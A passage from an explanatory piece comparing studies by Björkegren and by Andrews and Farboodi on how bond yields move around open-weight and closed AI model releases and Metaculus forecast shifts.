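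Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren compared releases by the model's score, by its distance from the best model of the time and, among open models, by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these consistently explained the difference in yields, nor did the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved.

That last finding conflicts with the main result of Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields fell mainly around releases that brought the forecast forward. The two studies use different samples, and half of Björkegren's releases are open-weight models, whose opposite effect could hide the pattern. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open-weight releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less significant.

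Björkegren's result also partly resolves the puzzle of repeated good surprises, because yields no longer drift in one direction when both kinds of release are counted. Part of the puzzle remains, since investors usually know in advance whether a lab publishes its weights and could have bought bonds before closed releases and sold them before open ones. Either they were slow to notice the pattern, or some of it is a coincidence in a sample of 47 releases.
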